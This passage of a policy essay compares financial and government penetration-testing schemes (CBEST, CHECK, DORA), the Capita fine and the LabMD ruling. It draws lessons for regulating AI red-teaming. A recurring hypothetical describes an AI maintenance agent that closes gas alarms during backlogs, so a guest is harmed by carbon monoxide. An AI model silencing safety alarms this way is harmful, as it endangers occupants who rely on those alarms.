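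The regulator first names the services to test, such as those whose disruption could threaten financial stability or cause customers intolerable harm. The firm proposes the computer systems that support each service and explains its choices. The two then agree what the testers should try to do to those systems, for example alter data or shut something down. A bank that expects a bad result for its payments service therefore cannot leave it out. In the carbon monoxide case, a regulator with this power could have required a test of the gas alarms, and the developer and landlord could not have negotiated to exclude them.

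The firm next hires threat intelligence analysts and penetration testers. The analysts spend about ten weeks working out who might attack the firm and how. The testers turn the most credible scenarios into a plan, present it to the regulator, and then attack the firm's live systems over roughly 14 weeks. Only a small group of senior staff know about the test. If the testers get stuck, the firm can help them past an obstacle so that they have time to try the later stages of an attack, but the regulator has to agree and the report has to mention the help.

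The Bank of England accredits the testing firms for CBEST, but they must also belong to CREST and follow its codes of conduct. CREST worked with regulators and the industry to develop the exams for the people who lead the work, and it handles complaints about testers. The regulators reviewed CREST's accreditation process before relying on it, and added requirements for finance. They did not delegate decisions about scope to CREST. The Bank's guide lists the CREST Defensible Penetration Test among its references, but a test can meet all the minimum criteria for a CBEST without following it.

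The Bank also expects firms and testers to report each other for cheating. A firm must tell CREST if its testers manipulate the process. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the firm has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff, altered the report or pressed for a positive result. Under CREST's specification, a tester with such suspicions can send the client a written objection, but the client may be the only one who reads it.

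The regulator receives the draft report, usually within two weeks of the end of testing, with personal data and sensitive technical details removed. The testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time, since real attackers may prepare for months. The test has no pass or fail result. The firm writes a repair plan, the regulator comments on it, and supervisors then track the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. The regulators also publish anonymised lessons for firms that did not take part.

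### CHECK

CHECK is closer to CREST's model because the customer and the testing company agree on the scope. Penetration tests of government and public-sector systems that hold classified data must use CHECK, according to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, Cradduck's (2025) blog post for the testing firm Pen Test Partners.

NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) limits that freedom. The people responsible for the system's risks must attend the scoping meeting, and a qualified team leader must identify the testing that would give a full picture of the system's weaknesses. If the customer insists on a test that the company considers inappropriate, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. If the customer excludes a critical component from the test, the company must find another way to assess it, such as checking its software version against lists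 of known flaws. The report must also explain any reduction in scope and any restriction that affected the work. If a developer refused a test, the report it later showed to a court would therefore include a record of the refusal.

The NCSC approves individual testers as well as the company. Until November 2024 it accepted certain examinations, but it now requires titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, at "Principal" level for team leaders and "Practitioner" level for other testers. This avoids one weakness of CREST's specification, which lets a testing firm deem its own staff competent.

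Every contract must allow the testing company to give the NCSC a copy of the report. Cradduck writes that the NCSC reviews reports and uses anonymised findings to identify national risks. But the standard puts duties on testing companies and gives the NCSC no power over a customer that ignores the findings, so the NCSC would need another regulator or a court to act against that customer.

### Threat-led testing under EU law

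The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires designated financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which cover the most important banks, the largest payment companies and insurers, and market infrastructure such as central securities depositories, unless the authority decides that a firm's risk does not justify a test.

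The firm chooses which critical functions to test, and its management body must approve the choice. The public authority then decides whether that scope would make the test effective. The testers must use at least three scenarios and spend at least 12 weeks on active attacks, though CREST sets no minimum duration.

An external team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The testing firm must supply five references and carry insurance against its own negligence. A similar insurance rule for AI red-teaming would help the injured guest if a careless firm couldn't pay damages. The financial firm checks these conditions before hiring, and the authority can stop the contract if it disagrees. The rules call for certificates that meet "recognised market standards", so a CREST qualification could count, but they don't reserve a role for any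 private body. In exceptional cases, a financial firm may hire testers who don't meet some of the criteria if the firm reduces the resulting risks. AI red-teaming might need a similar exception for some years, because few people have five years' experience of it.

A financial firm can use its own staff as testers if the authority agrees, but it must use external testers for every third test. The same rule would be a sensible compromise for AI developers with internal red teams.

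After the test, the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the faults. For each fault, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of not fixing it. The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules (Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* reproduces the provision). A firm can lose the attestation through a breach of secrecy or unethical conduct during the test. Like CREST's sign-off, the attestation covers only the test, not the firm's security.

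### The Capita penalty

CBEST and DORA involve regulators in testing before an incident, whereas the ICO judged Capita's testing only after the ransomware attack. Its *Penalty Notice* (2025) shows that the ICO first proposed fines of £45 million. Capita admitted the breaches and settled for £14 million, but that penalty also covered its slow response to security alerts, not just poor testing.

Testers had reported the key weakness to Capita three times, in August 2022, January 2023 and February 2023. They rated it a high risk in one part of the business and a medium risk in another. Capita repaired one instance on 22 March 2023, the day the attackers got in, but had not repaired the other. It told the ICO that it could not analyse its test reports together because its businesses ran separately, but its policy required them to send every report to a central security office.

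The ICO accepted that Capita could not test every system. It expected the company either to test the systems that held large amounts of sensitive data or to apply to them what it had learned elsewhere. Capita pointed to its automated vulnerability scans, but the ICO did not accept them as a replacement for penetration tests. The ICO also took into account that restructuring the administrator accounts would have been expensive and slow, but thought a company of Capita's size, with that much personal data, should have done it. A negligence court weighs burden against risk in much the same way.

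The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) advises other organisations to share penetration-test findings internally so that they can fix a problem everywhere it occurs. An AI developer should do the same across its products. If testers find an agent closing gas alarms in a hotel, the developer has little excuse for not checking the version it sells for flats.

Capita held ISO 27001 certification, but the ICO used the standard against the company, citing its requirement to deal promptly with known technical weaknesses. When the ICO sets a fine, it must consider whether the company followed an approved code of conduct or certification scheme. It found nothing relevant to that factor in Capita's case. A certificate that impresses customers may therefore receive no formal credit from a regulator that has not approved the scheme.

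In 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 breach, and listed simulated attacks among the precautions the airline could have taken. Alston & Bird compare the Capita case with the ICO's actions against Advanced Computer Software Group, DPP Law and 23andMe.

### *LabMD* and the order to be reasonable

The ICO could fine Capita for failing to provide "appropriate" security because it was judging past conduct on a detailed record. Requiring a company to maintain reasonable security in future is harder, as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found.

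LabMD was a small medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. A file-sharing program installed on its billing manager's computer exposed a file with the personal information of about 9,300 people. The FTC found LabMD's security unfair to consumers and ordered it to set up a programme "reasonably designed" to protect their data. LabMD challenged the order, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated it in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness had been an unfair practice (Justia, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2018), so the decision does not excuse poor security.

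The order failed because it prohibited nothing specific. It commanded LabMD to replace its whole programme to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates Cease and Desist Order as Unenforceable*). The court imagined the FTC later accusing LabMD of disobeying, with the FTC's expert testifying that a reasonable programme includes a certain safeguard and LabMD's expert disagreeing. Because the order never mentioned the safeguard, the judge could not fairly punish LabMD for leaving it out. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* notes that a court would have had no way to determine whether LabMD was complying.

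A jury can still decide that a developer was careless, because it hears evidence about one accident and then awards damages. But a regulator might be unable to enforce an order telling the maintenance agent's developer to "conduct reasonable red-teaming." It would do better to require the developer to test the agent on 1,000 gas alarms during backlogs, report the results by a fixed date, and prevent the agent from closing gas alarms until it passes. A published standard is useful to a regulator largely because it can supply such details.

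The FTC changed its practice after the decision. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then the agency's head of consumer protection, explained that its new orders named specific safeguards. The orders also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and let the FTC approve or reject the assessors every two years.

### AI rules in the EU and Britain

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards and publishes references to those it accepts. If a company follows one of these "harmonised" standards, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies between the company and its regulator, whereas the American presumptions discussed earlier would bind an injured claimant.

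For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has set in advance. A harmonised standard could provide methods for choosing them, such as a way to set the largest acceptable share of silenced alarms. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules.

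Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including adversarial testing. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can meet these duties. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff to evaluate their models, and to report on the results to the EU's AI Office. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

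These developers can demonstrate compliance by following the code, but doing so does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code mainly covers catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, so it would not have led anyone to test how a maintenance agent handles gas alarms.

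The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. The code requires developers to test their systems before release ("shall") and recommends that they use independent security testers with relevant skills ("should"). Later that year, the European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that companies in other countries can also adopt. Both documents are aimed at security rather than at dangerous mistakes an agent makes with no attacker involved.

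### Conformity and compensation

A developer that satisfies its regulator can still lose a lawsuit. The AI Act leaves people's existing rights to compensation intact, and compliance with voluntary standards is not a defence under the Product Liability Directive. Negligence courts generally treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, but not as conclusive proof. This makes sense because regulators write rules for thousands of products, and a court has to decide what a particular company should have done about a particular danger.

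Capita's fine goes to the state, and people affected by the breach are pursuing their own civil claims, in which they have to prove their losses. If a regulator fined the maintenance agent's developer for poor testing, the guest would have useful evidence of a breach of duty but would still have to prove causation.

Records made for a regulator could still help a careful developer. A file showing that the regulator approved the scope of the test, saw the full results and accepted the fixes would be far more persuasive to a jury than a report that only the developer and its testers had read.

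### Have tested standards worked?

Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, argued in 2025 that security standards enforced by testing have been at best a partial success. Two cases support his view. Capita tested often but left out the systems that mattered. Heartland lost card data despite its certificate of compliance, and its insurers sued Trustwave, the assessor. Both companies had a strong influence over their own assessments, Capita by choosing the targets and Heartland by hiring the assessor.

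Even the best testing schemes leave firms exposed. In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, a commentator describes CBEST assessments as limited and tied to one point in time, and notes that testers succeeded with 469 attack tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 each. If firms in one of Britain's most closely supervised industries remain that vulnerable, an AI developer with a compliance certificate may not be very safe either.

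The best reply is that most of these failures came from not using the test results. Capita's testers found the weakness more than seven months before the attack. If a regulator had read their report and supervised the repairs, as in CBEST, Capita would probably have dealt with it sooner. The 469 successes can also count in the scheme's favour, because they gave the firms something to repair. Nobody has shown how many breaches the schemes prevented. Regulators choose the most important firms for testing, so comparing those firms with the rest would be weak evidence of whether the tests worked.

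Baker's doubt applies less strongly to accidents than to attacks. Criminals study a bank's defences and look for whatever its testers missed, so a security standard starts to become outdated as soon as it is published. Gas leaks don't adapt to tests, so if testers base their alarms on realistic conditions and the agent handles them well, the result should hold until somebody changes the agent or its surroundings. A standard for AI red-teaming might therefore do more to prevent accidents such as carbon monoxide poisoning than to stop deliberate attacks, provided that it requires testers to look for accidents.

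### What a regulator needs

A regulator deciding whether to rely on a private standard for AI red-teaming should look for six things.

- *Open drafting.* European supervisors held public consultations on the DORA testing rules and asked groups representing banks, insurers and markets for advice. An AI standard also needs what CREST's group of advisers lacked, people who can speak for those outside the contract, such as tenants and their visitors.
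- *Mandatory wording.* The NCSC uses "must" for nearly every duty in CHECK, so it can tell whether a company has complied. After *LabMD*, a regulator that copied CREST's "should" items into an order could find them hard to enforce.
- *Version control.* The CHECK standard has a dated list of changes and a yearly review. Without one, a regulator has to reconstruct what the rules were. The ICO cited a 2024 edition of one set of security controls against Capita for a breach in 2023, and had to add that the relevant requirements dated from 2015.
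- *Oversight of testers.* The Bank of England accredits testers on top of CREST's checks, and EU authorities can veto a firm's choice. A regulator of AI would need staff who know enough about red-teaming to use such a veto well.
- *Access to results.* CBEST and CHECK secure this through clauses in the testing contract, before anyone knows what the report will contain. The regulator should also receive the list of exclusions, because a gap in the scope can matter more than any finding.
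- *Sanctions.* The penalty should fall on a developer that hides a fault or leaves it unrepaired. If regulators punished developers simply because testers found faults, developers would look for worse testers. CBEST avoids this by having no pass mark, while the ICO fined Capita partly for leaving a known weakness in place.
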